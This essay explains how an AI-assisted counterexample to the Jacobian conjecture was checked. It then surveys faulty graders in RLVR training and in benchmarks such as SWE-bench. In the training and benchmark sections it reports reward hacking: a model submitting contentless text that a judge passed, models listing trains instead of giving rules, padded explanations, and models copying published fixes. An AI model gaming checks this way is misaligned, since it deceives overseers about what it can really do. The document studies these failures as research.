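The Jacobian matrix of a map shows how fast each output changes with each input. In the example, its rows are (1, 2*y*) and (0, 1), so its determinant is 1 × 1 − 2*y* × 0 = 1. If the determinant at a point is not zero, the map is reversible near that point, because it sends nearby points to different places.

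If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, because the determinants of the map and its inverse multiply to 1, and two polynomials can do that only if both are constants. In 1939 the mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller raised the converse, known as the Jacobian conjecture, which states that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

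In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao explains the conjecture as the claim that a polynomial map that is reversible near every point is reversible as a whole. The same claim is false for functions in general. The exponential function on the complex numbers is reversible near every point because its derivative is never zero, but it is not reversible as a whole because it equals 1 at both 0 and 2π*i*.

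### The calculation

Alpöge's map takes three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and returns

*f*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*f*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

*f*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

It is a counterexample if two different points have the same image and the determinant is a nonzero constant.

The points take only a few lines of arithmetic. At (0, 0, −1/4) every term with a factor of *x* or *y* vanishes, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2, so

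*f*₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

*f*₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,

*f*₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The two points therefore have the same image, (−1/4, 0, 0), and so does a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2). An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points, but a function gives only one output for each input, so the map has no inverse, polynomial or otherwise.

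A computer algebra program can expand the determinant almost instantly. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) breaks the map into smaller steps that a person can check by hand. The determinant of the whole map is the product of the determinants of these steps.

| Step | Quantities after the step | Determinant of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x*, *s* = *xy*, *t* = *x*²*z* | *x*³ |
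| 2 | *x*, *g* = 2 − 3*s* − *t*, *u* = 1 + *s* | 1 |
| 3 | *x*, *g*, *w* = *gu* | *g* |
| 4 | *C* = *gx*, *P* = −3*w*² + 4*w* + 2*g*, *Q* = −*w*³ + *w*² + *gw* | 2*g*² |
| 5 | *C*, *P*/*C*, *Q*/*C*² | 1/*C*³ |

Only the fourth step takes any work. *C* contributes a factor of *g*, while *P* and *Q* contribute 2(−3*w*² + 2*w* + *g*) − *w*(−6*w* + 4), which simplifies to 2*g*. The product of all five determinants is

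*x*³ · 1 · *g* · 2*g*² / (*gx*)³ = 2.

Multiplying out the last row gives *f*₃, *f*₂ and *f*₁, in that order. Swapping the first and third outputs restores Alpöge's order and changes the determinant's sign, so the determinant of his map is −2. This argument covers only points where *C* is not zero, because the last step divides by *C*. But the determinant is a polynomial, so it must also equal −2 where *C* is zero.

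### Why the source of the map doesn't matter

The calculation does not depend on who or what proposed the map. Step 2 of the circularity objection, that doubts about the candidate carry over to the grader, therefore fails. The grader is arithmetic, and a language model's tendency to make things up is no reason to doubt that −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

The check also never passes a wrong map, so *f* in the first section's formula is 0. A pass is therefore conclusive no matter how unreliable the candidate is or how many maps it proposes, even if a developer trained or selected the model on this check.

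A model's opinion was much less reliable than the calculation. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. Cook had not given Claude the map to check, so the exchange is little evidence of how well it does algebra, but a judge that relied on such an answer would have rejected a correct result.

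The check still depends on someone calculating correctly, and people make mistakes. In his post, for example, Tao counts the coefficients that must vanish for the determinant to be constant and gives 1,299, but his own formula yields 1,329. The error doesn't affect the counterexample, and any reader can correct it.

Others have repeated the main calculation with different tools. The journalist Eva Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said it had been through Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, by the time he woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used another proof checker, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They also proved that the entries in their Jacobian matrix are the partial derivatives of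 the map, so the program cannot have computed the determinant of the wrong matrix.

Claude Fable 5 assisted Gao with proofs and writing, Tao used a chatbot to confirm several calculations, and Ramos and colleagues used AI to help construct their formal proofs. The circularity objection doesn't apply here because readers don't have to trust the models. Isabelle checked the formal proofs, regardless of who wrote them, and readers can redo the arithmetic above by hand.

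Keller posed the problem in 1939, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen a definition of success to suit their answer.

### Certificates, and the difference between finding and checking

Alpöge's map and two of the points form a certificate, which is data that makes a claim checkable by a short calculation. The factors of 8,051, from the first section, are a smaller certificate. Finding them by dividing by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, since 83 is the 23rd prime, while checking them takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply the factors at once, but finding them can be beyond any known method on ordinary computers.

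Finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was also much harder than checking one. Alpöge's map has degree seven, so no term multiplies more than seven variables, counting repeats. A map of that degree can have a determinant of degree 18, with 1,329 coefficients that must all be zero for the determinant to be constant. Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients in total, so there are far more conditions to meet than numbers to adjust. Tao concludes that brute force would have been very unlikely to find such a map. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* suggests that the AI combined learned intuition with extensive computation, but this is a guess about the method.

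Many claims that something exists have certificates:

- **An equation has a solution.** The solution is the certificate, and substituting it into the equation is the check.
- **A number has factors.** One of the factors is enough, since a division confirms it.
- **A general statement is false.** A counterexample certifies this if a calculation can confirm that it meets the statement's conditions and breaks its conclusion.

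In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. A "no" may have no such certificate. A failed certificate shows only that the attempt was wrong, not that the answer is "no". For example, 81 is not a factor of 8,051, but 8,051 is still not prime.

It is generally harder to certify that nothing of a certain kind exists. A fast program shows that a computer can do a task in a given time, but not that a faster program is impossible. If the Jacobian conjecture had been true, no list of well-behaved maps could have shown it, because there are infinitely many others, so it would have needed a proof. Mathematicians offered many proofs, and SciTechDaily reports that even those of Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, two famous 20th-century mathematicians, contained subtle errors. A long formal proof can certify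 such a claim, because a program can check each step.

Some negative claims do have short certificates. One can show that 8,053 is prime by dividing it by each of the 24 primes up to 89, but this method would take far too long for a very large number. Vaughan Pratt proved in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate, which relies on a theorem about remainders instead of a search for factors.

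The claim that an essay is good is hard to check for a different reason. The essay is short enough to read, but even with a rubric, there is no agreed rule for getting the right verdict from the text. A program could count words or spelling mistakes, but those counts wouldn't measure whether the essay is good.

### What the calculation leaves open

The counterexample disproves the conjecture for three or more variables. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains that one can add variables and have the map return them unchanged. The determinant is still −2, and the same points still map to a single output. Variables cannot be removed in this way, so the counterexample does not resolve the two-variable case, which was still open in November 2026, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026). Gao notes that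 earlier work had ruled out two-variable counterexamples only up to degree 100.

The calculation also cannot show how much of the discovery was Claude's. SciTechDaily noted in July that nobody had published the prompts or the model's output. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who cautioned that the discovery had taken more than a one-line prompt. It also reports that OpenAI researcher Aaron Lou said an internal version of the company's Codex model had found essentially the same map on its own. Readers have to take Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of the map's origin on trust.

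Mathematicians disagreed about how much the result explains. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University says the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing" beyond the fact that there are a lot of polynomials, which machines can check more easily than people. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers was more impressed. The Next Web reports that he called the result amazing and said it was the first problem outside his own area solved by an AI that was big enough for him to have heard of. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that people can check the answer but that it would be nice to be able to "tell a story" about it.

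Tao published such a story two days after the announcement. It starts with a map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Three different pairs give the cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), because any of its three factors could have been the linear polynomial. Near any one pair whose polynomials share no root, however, the map is reversible, because a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly and one can still tell which root came from the linear polynomial. Tao then fixes the scale of the two polynomials and one coefficient of the cubic. Three freely chosen numbers then describe each pair, and the result is Alpöge's map after simple changes of variable. The algebra confirms that three free numbers suffice, but Tao admits that he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why.

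Gao describes an infinite family of counterexamples that Alexis Gallagher announced the day after Alpöge's post. Gao also describes David Speyer's geometric explanation, which is based on the tangent lines of a plane curve, and extends it to construct new examples in four and five dimensions. In September Arno van den Essen, who wrote a standard book on the conjecture, published *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

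Blumberg's judgment now looks too harsh, since mathematicians learned a good deal by studying the map. But he was right that the formula did not come with an explanation. The calculation showed that Alpöge's map was a counterexample before anyone outside Anthropic had explained why it worked, and it would have been just as conclusive if nobody ever had.

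## Checking mathematical answers during training, by rule and by model

The check on Alpöge's map never passes a wrong map, no matter how many someone submits. Developers also use automatic checks on mathematics to train language models, but those checkers make mistakes, and a model may submit millions of answers during training. Training changes the model in response to the checker's verdicts, so a checker's mistake that is rare at the start can be common by the end.

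Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of checkers' errors and report that most open reasoning models now rely on the method. One round of training works like this:

1. The developer takes a question with a known final answer.
2. The candidate writes several solutions, for example eight, with some randomness so that they differ.
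3. A checker extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with the reference answer. The score, or reward, is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
5. It adjusts the candidate's parameters so that solutions with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable.

A common algorithm for the last two steps, GRPO, subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If *k* of *G* solutions pass, the push on each one is

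√((*G* − *k*)/*k*) for a pass and −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)) for a fail.

If two of the eight solutions pass, each gets a push of 1.73, but if only one passes, it gets 2.65. The larger push helps when the candidate has solved a hard question, but it also gives a false acceptance the most influence when the other seven solutions fail. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the push is zero and the candidate learns nothing from the question.

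### The same answers, checked in two ways

Most of these checkers are computed graders that apply hand-written rules to decide whether two expressions are equal. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared them with judge models on answers to questions from four mathematical datasets. GPT-4o decided whether each of 8,000 answers matched its reference. On a sample of 1,000 answers, its labels agreed closely with those of two people (kappa = 0.93).

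When three rule checkers graded answers from one strong model, at least 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. But the simplest checker, which mainly compares strings of characters, rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on a harder dataset. One rejected answer was 45°, where the reference answer was π/4, the same angle. Stronger models had more correct answers rejected, because the questions that only they can solve tend to have complicated answers.

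*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to measure how often checkers reject correct answers, without anyone labelling answers. The method rewrites a reference answer in ways that cannot change its value, so a checker should accept every version. Four widely used rule checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. A model's published accuracy can therefore depend heavily on which checker graded its answers. Gupta and Joshi add that the same audit found a checker that wrongly accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect.

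A judge model can recognise that two answers are equal even when no programmer has written a rule for that case. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports training experiments in which a strong judge mattered more when the answers were harder to verify.

The comparison in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) covered one rule checker and 13 models, on 168 cases.

Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of grader. The rule checked every answer, and a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters then rechecked the answers that the rule had marked wrong. They tested the judge both as released and after fine-tuning it to check answers. The table shows each checker's errors on one dataset. It also shows the highest average accuracy that the candidate, Qwen2.5-7B, reached on six mathematical benchmarks when trained with that checker. The candidate's accuracy before training was 41.0%.

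| Checker | Right answers that it failed | Wrong answers among its passes | Candidate's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 6.5% | 0.5% | 55.0% |
| Rule, then judge as released | 3.2% | 1.4% | 57.3% |
| Rule, then fine-tuned judge | 2.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |

Using the released judge halved the false rejections and produced a gain of 2.3 points. On general science questions, where the same rule rejected 53% of correct answers, adding a different judge produced a gain of 3.6 points. False rejections therefore hold back training because the candidate gets no credit for good solutions, though they don't reward bad ones.

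### How the fine-tuned judge failed

The candidate learned to fool the fine-tuned judge, even though that judge had been more accurate than the original on the four datasets. It had passed 62% of the correct answers that the rule had failed, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and the answers it passed were more often correct. But after about 450 rounds of training, the candidate's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers did not. The assessment later fell steeply, and so did accuracy on the benchmarks. The candidate had learned to submit text with no mathematical content, which the judge passed.

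This differs from the failure in step 3 of the circularity objection, in which the candidate and grader make the same mistake. The judge had the reference answer, and the candidate's text was obviously not a solution. The judge's fitted parameters happened to produce a pass on that text, and training on the verdicts led the candidate to it, as expected from step 4.

GPT-4o is a judge model too, and people had checked its labels only on ordinary answers. The fall in benchmark accuracy is separate evidence that its assessment was right.

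Other judges were harder to fool. Huang and colleagues tested 13 kinds of deceptive non-answer on a range of models. A small mathematical model accepted one kind 77.9% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B, a large general model, accepted only 1.2% of the non-answers on average. A mathematical model just as large accepted 12.0%, so size alone was not enough. The most resistant judges came from the xVerify family, which return a verdict without writing out reasoning first. When they trained a candidate with one of these judges, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment.

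The released 1.5-billion-parameter judge was also easy to fool in these tests, although the candidate never exploited it in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the candidate was too weak to find a way to do so. If so, a training run without reward hacking is poor evidence that a stronger candidate would not fool the same judge.

### One hundred attempts

An error rate that looks harmless in a test can matter a great deal in a search. If 60% of the answers behind the table were right, the checker with the fine-tuned judge passed about 2.5% of the wrong ones. Suppose that a checker passes each wrong attempt with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* wrong attempts passes is

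1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 15% for eight attempts and 87% for 100. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% reduces the figure for 100 attempts to about 10%, but it climbs back to 63% for 1,000.

Attempts at the same question are rarely independent. Suppose the checker accepts every answer on 2% of questions and no wrong answers on the rest. The chance of a false acceptance on a random question is then 2%, however many attempts the candidate makes. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight solutions to the same question, though differences in difficulty may explain part of it. With an average error rate of 2%, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 100 attempts will usually be below the 87% expected if attempts were independent.

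But training involves far more than 100 attempts. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the candidate wrote eight solutions to each of 1,024 questions in each round, or about 3.7 million solutions in 450 rounds. A kind of false acceptance that occurs once in 100,000 solutions would probably not appear in a test of 2,000 answers, but it would occur about 37 times in those 450 rounds even if training had no effect on its frequency. Each occurrence also makes similar answers more likely.

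This works only if the wrong answers that pass share a feature that the candidate can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether the errors share such a feature matters more than how often the checker errs. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, and a model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the errors. In another, on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly passed answers that contained a particular word, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

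### Lists that pass as rules

Computed graders can have loopholes of this kind too. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model receives descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must find a general rule for the labels. For example, a train might be eastbound if it has a red car. A program applies the proposed rule to the trains in the puzzle and passes it if every label is correct.

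A model can also pass by listing the eastbound trains, since the list gives the right label for every train in the puzzle. But a list isn't a rule and would be useless for a new train. To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, left their colours and other properties alone, and ran the check again. The red-car rule still passes, while a list of the old names fails.

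Each model was given 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 passed the original check with a list or its equivalent on only four, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano did so on 368, including 184 of the 250 hardest. On those 250, GPT-5 nano found a genuine rule 3% of the time and GPT-5 did so 50% of the time. Under the original check, GPT-5 nano would have scored well above GPT-5 on them, at about 77% to 50%.

Helff and colleagues found no such shortcuts in models trained without RLVR. This comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models known to have had RLVR took no shortcuts either. A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model identically, except that they rewarded one using the original check and the other using the check with new names. With the original check,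 the two scores separated after about 250 steps and were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale by step 500. With new names, the gap stayed near zero.

The improved check would still pass an answer that described every eastbound train in full detail without naming any, although such an answer would be no more general than a list. Testing the proposed rule on trains outside the puzzle would catch many of these answers.

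### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training against a faulty checker makes a candidate worse. Let *p* be the share of the candidate's answers that pass, and *q* the share of those passes that are wrong. They assume that the checker never fails a right answer, so the candidate's accuracy is

*c* = *p*(1 − *q*).

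If *p* rises from 60% to 80% while *q* rises from 10% to 40%, the reward improves but accuracy falls from 54% to 48%. In general, with a dot for the rate of change during training, accuracy falls while reward rises whenever

*pq̇* > (1 − *q*)*ṗ* > 0.

The left side is the accuracy lost as passes shift towards wrong answers, and the middle is the accuracy gained from the higher pass rate.

They also derive a condition for *q* to grow. Divide the possible answers into right ones (R), wrong ones that pass (W) and ones that fail (F). For each group, let **s** be the direction in which a small change to the candidate's parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Then *q* grows exactly when

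(**s**_W − **s**_R) · (**s**_R − **s**_F) + *q*|**s**_W − **s**_R|² > 0.

The dot product is positive if changes that favour right answers over failing ones also favour wrong passes over right answers. The term with *q* is never negative. It arises because wrong passes contribute to the reward in proportion to their share, so training pushes harder towards them as their share grows. In a simple simulation, accuracy rose throughout when 10% of passes were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when half were.

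The training logs alone cannot show whether the checker has passed wrong answers, because they contain no verdicts except the checker's own. Suppose two runs have identical verdicts, but every pass is right in one and some passes are wrong in the other. The logs will look the same, so a program that relies only on them must flag a problem equally often in both. A person reading the logs may well notice that an answer is nonsense, but only by using outside knowledge of what a right answer looks like.

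Moya and colleagues propose supplying such knowledge through audits, which establish whether a sample of the passing answers are right. They tested this on a small language model trained to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker examined only the last two digits, and each question included a hint in which only those two digits were right. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed, but only 2.2% were right. When audits covered a quarter of the passing answers and training made the errors they found less probable, 95.2% of answers were right. The researchers had planted the loophole and shown the model examples of it beforehand, so the experiment does not measure how often models exploit such loopholes in practice. They also assume that the checker never rejects a right answer, which is unrealistic for mathematical checkers.

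### Explanations with an exact score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where researchers can calculate how good an answer is, whereas in most studies of reward hacking they can only estimate it. A small program uses ten features to decide whether to allow or block an action, such as sending data outside a company. The candidate must explain the decision by citing the features responsible for it. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of features, another program can check them all and find every minimal set that settles the decision. The exact score rewards an explanation for citing the features that matter and penalises it for citing others.

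The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact score as its reward, then repeated the training with various faulty checkers. The model's exact score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

| Reward used in training | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Judge model reads which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |
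| Exact score for an out-of-date version of the program | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Exact score with random errors in reading 15% of features | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Whether the explanation states the right decision | 0.714 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

The worst results came from a faulty computed checker. Citing extra features can never make a set insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when three settled the decision. In the first of the two runs, this checker gave the model 0.940 on test cases while the exact score had fallen to 0.667. With the checker that looked only at the decision, nearly all explanations passed at once. All explanations in a group therefore usually got the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

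The judge model did no measurable harm, but it only identified the features that an explanation cited, and a program calculated the score from them. There was also only one such run, which involved 1,200 explanations at eight per step. The fine-tuned judge in Huang and colleagues' experiment had graded millions of solutions before it failed.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. The rate was 50% for the checker that looked only at the decision, 21% for the one that padding defeated and 9% for the judge. This rate and whether a checker scored too generously or too strictly helped predict the kind of damage it would do. The size of the damage was harder to predict. In ten further runs with other software and models, the checker that padding defeated always lowered the exact score, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of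 about 0.22, and in three of those runs the difference could have been due to chance.

Steps 2 and 3 of the circularity objection do not apply to a computed grader, because it has no opinions about mathematics or trains for a candidate to share, but step 4 still applies. The programs that checked train labels, final digits and sufficient features all applied their rules correctly, but each rule left out part of what people wanted, and training produced candidates that exploited the omission. A test suite for software can be incomplete in the same way, while the certificate for Alpöge's map covers everything the claim requires. Because a gap may matter only once a candidate has learned to exploit it, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the candidate's own answers at both the start and the end of training.

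## Software tests as graders of code

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A suite of such tests is a computed grader. It also serves as the specification, the formal statement of what counts as success, which a person or a model has to write.

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, grades AI-written code with tests. Each task comes from a real problem that someone reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that a programmer later fixed. The grading works like this:

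1. The candidate receives the problem report and the project's code as it stood before the fix.
2. The candidate edits the code. Programmers call such an edit a patch.
3. A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the candidate hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass on correctly repaired code. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else.
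4. The patch passes only if every test in both sets passes.

The tests come from the original fix, and most of them confirm that this fix works but may reject other working fixes. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A bug report describes a date field that crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", a value the bug report never mentions. A patch that returns the submitted values stops the crash but fails the test.

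### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9% and progress had slowed, which raised the question of whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

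- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** demand a particular way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the report doesn't mention. A working patch that uses another name fails.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for behaviour that the report doesn't ask for. In one task, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once. The candidate receives a report of only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
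- **Other faults (5.1%)** fit neither description.

That makes 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. OpenAI's summary describes all 82 as having tests that reject correct solutions, but its breakdown clearly supports this only for the 75 tasks in the first two groups.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 often failed them, so they are not a representative sample. Unfair tests cause failures, so they are probably much rarer among the other 362 tasks. The 16% figure is correct only if those 362 have no faults, so the true share is likely to be higher. The selection also made the audit a poor way to find tests that pass wrong code, because candidates rarely fail tasks with such tests.

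### Answers the models had already seen

If no candidate could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 similar tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the report. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A narrow test can therefore favour a candidate that has memorised the original fix over one that solves the problem in its own way.

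OpenAI tested whether other models had been trained on the tasks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns per task. One judge model labelled how much each answer revealed. Because GPT-5 had access to the original fix, a second judge checked that it hadn't revealed too much in its questions. People then reviewed the strongest examples. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem report for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

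The use of judge models matters little here, because anyone can compare the reproduced text with the original. The examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how many. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. In some, the tests are too strict. In others, the instructions mislead the candidate or omit something the tests require. Still others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete patch can pass.

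An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents based on its Codex software inspected and ran the code, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they consulted the automated analysis, and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

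OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells models that are ranked on these benchmarks, and unfair tests lower their scores. But two groups outside the company have since examined the same benchmark.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 tasks. They work for Scale AI and Reflection AI, and Da helped create the original benchmark. In the last of several rounds, AI audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether the reported faults were real. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks, so a model's report of a fault was useful but far from conclusive.

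When the engineers rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its fix wrote a patch from the new instructions alone. The engineers kept the new wording only if that patch passed the hidden tests. In one task, the tests required the name "Sample" for an application, but candidates reasonably wrote "Sample.app". No system had solved the task before, but all five did once the instructions included removing ".app".

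Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark. Many repairs only corrected the grading software, for example to stop it from running unrelated tests. The faults that OpenAI counted (unstated requirements, contradictory instructions and inadequate tests) were the main problem in 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark, slightly below OpenAI's estimate. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark.

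The review also found undeserved passes. One model had copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it passed only 237 of them when the researchers blocked its access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from projects' histories.

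### Using models to check the tests

Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, checked both benchmarks with two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models read each task's instructions and tests, and the researchers flagged a task only if both judged that its tests would reject some reasonable fix. They first tried this on 206 tasks already labeled unfair or fair based on earlier reviews and results. They flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones.

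The judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. On average, the 30 best systems on Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Unfair tests would produce this gap, although the judges might also have flagged tasks that were simply hard.

To separate these explanations, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed them. Each loosened test still had to fail the unrepaired code and pass the original fix. Of the rerun patches, 61% passed. But when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests also passed. Some of the 61% must therefore be wrong patches that passed because the test was weaker, so 61% is an upper limit on the share that the original tests had wrongly rejected. The check also wasn't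 independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two judges.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for SWE-Gym, a set of similar tasks for training. A model that suspects a test is unfair must write an alternative fix and show that the test rejects it. The audit flagged tests as unfair in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%. Running a test proves that it rejects the alternative fix, but someone must still judge whether that fix is correct, and in this audit models made that judgment.

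### Tests that pass wrong code

A weak test is easier to expose than an unfair one, since one clearly wrong patch that passes is enough. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses SWE-ABS, a project that added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. If those rejections were right, only about 80% of the patches that passed the original tests were correct.

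But the SWE-ABS researchers had first found that some of their new tests, on 53 of the 500 tasks, depended on details of the original fix, and they revised or removed those tests. Stricter tests can lower both *f*, the share of wrong answers that pass, and *s*, the share of right answers that pass. A suite that accepted only the original fix, character for character, would pass no wrong patches but would reject almost every other correct patch.

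Judge models also have both kinds of fault, and their verdicts can be unstable. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of several benchmarks for AI agents. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, which uses tests, 6 of 66 tasks accepted a corrupted output. In MCP-Atlas, which uses a judge model, the verdict on 72 of 500 tasks changed when the judge model was rerun on identical input. A faulty test usually makes the same mistake every time, so a maintainer who finds it can correct it permanently. But if nobody finds it, a candidate in training can be rewarded repeatedly for the same wrong program.

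### Training on a leaky test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such rewards affect a candidate. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main predictions and analyses before collecting the data. The experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as in the mathematical experiments, but with tests as the checker.

The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A separate project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 exercises in ten runs of 400 steps each. Five runs used the original tests for rewards, which pass some wrong programs, and five used the MBPP+ tests. Zhang then scored all the models on 292 new exercises, using only the larger test suites.

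The models trained on leaky tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward and scored only 0.20 points lower on the new exercises. The upper confidence limit for this drop in score was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The leaky tests made the models' progress look greater than it was, but did not measurably harm their ability.

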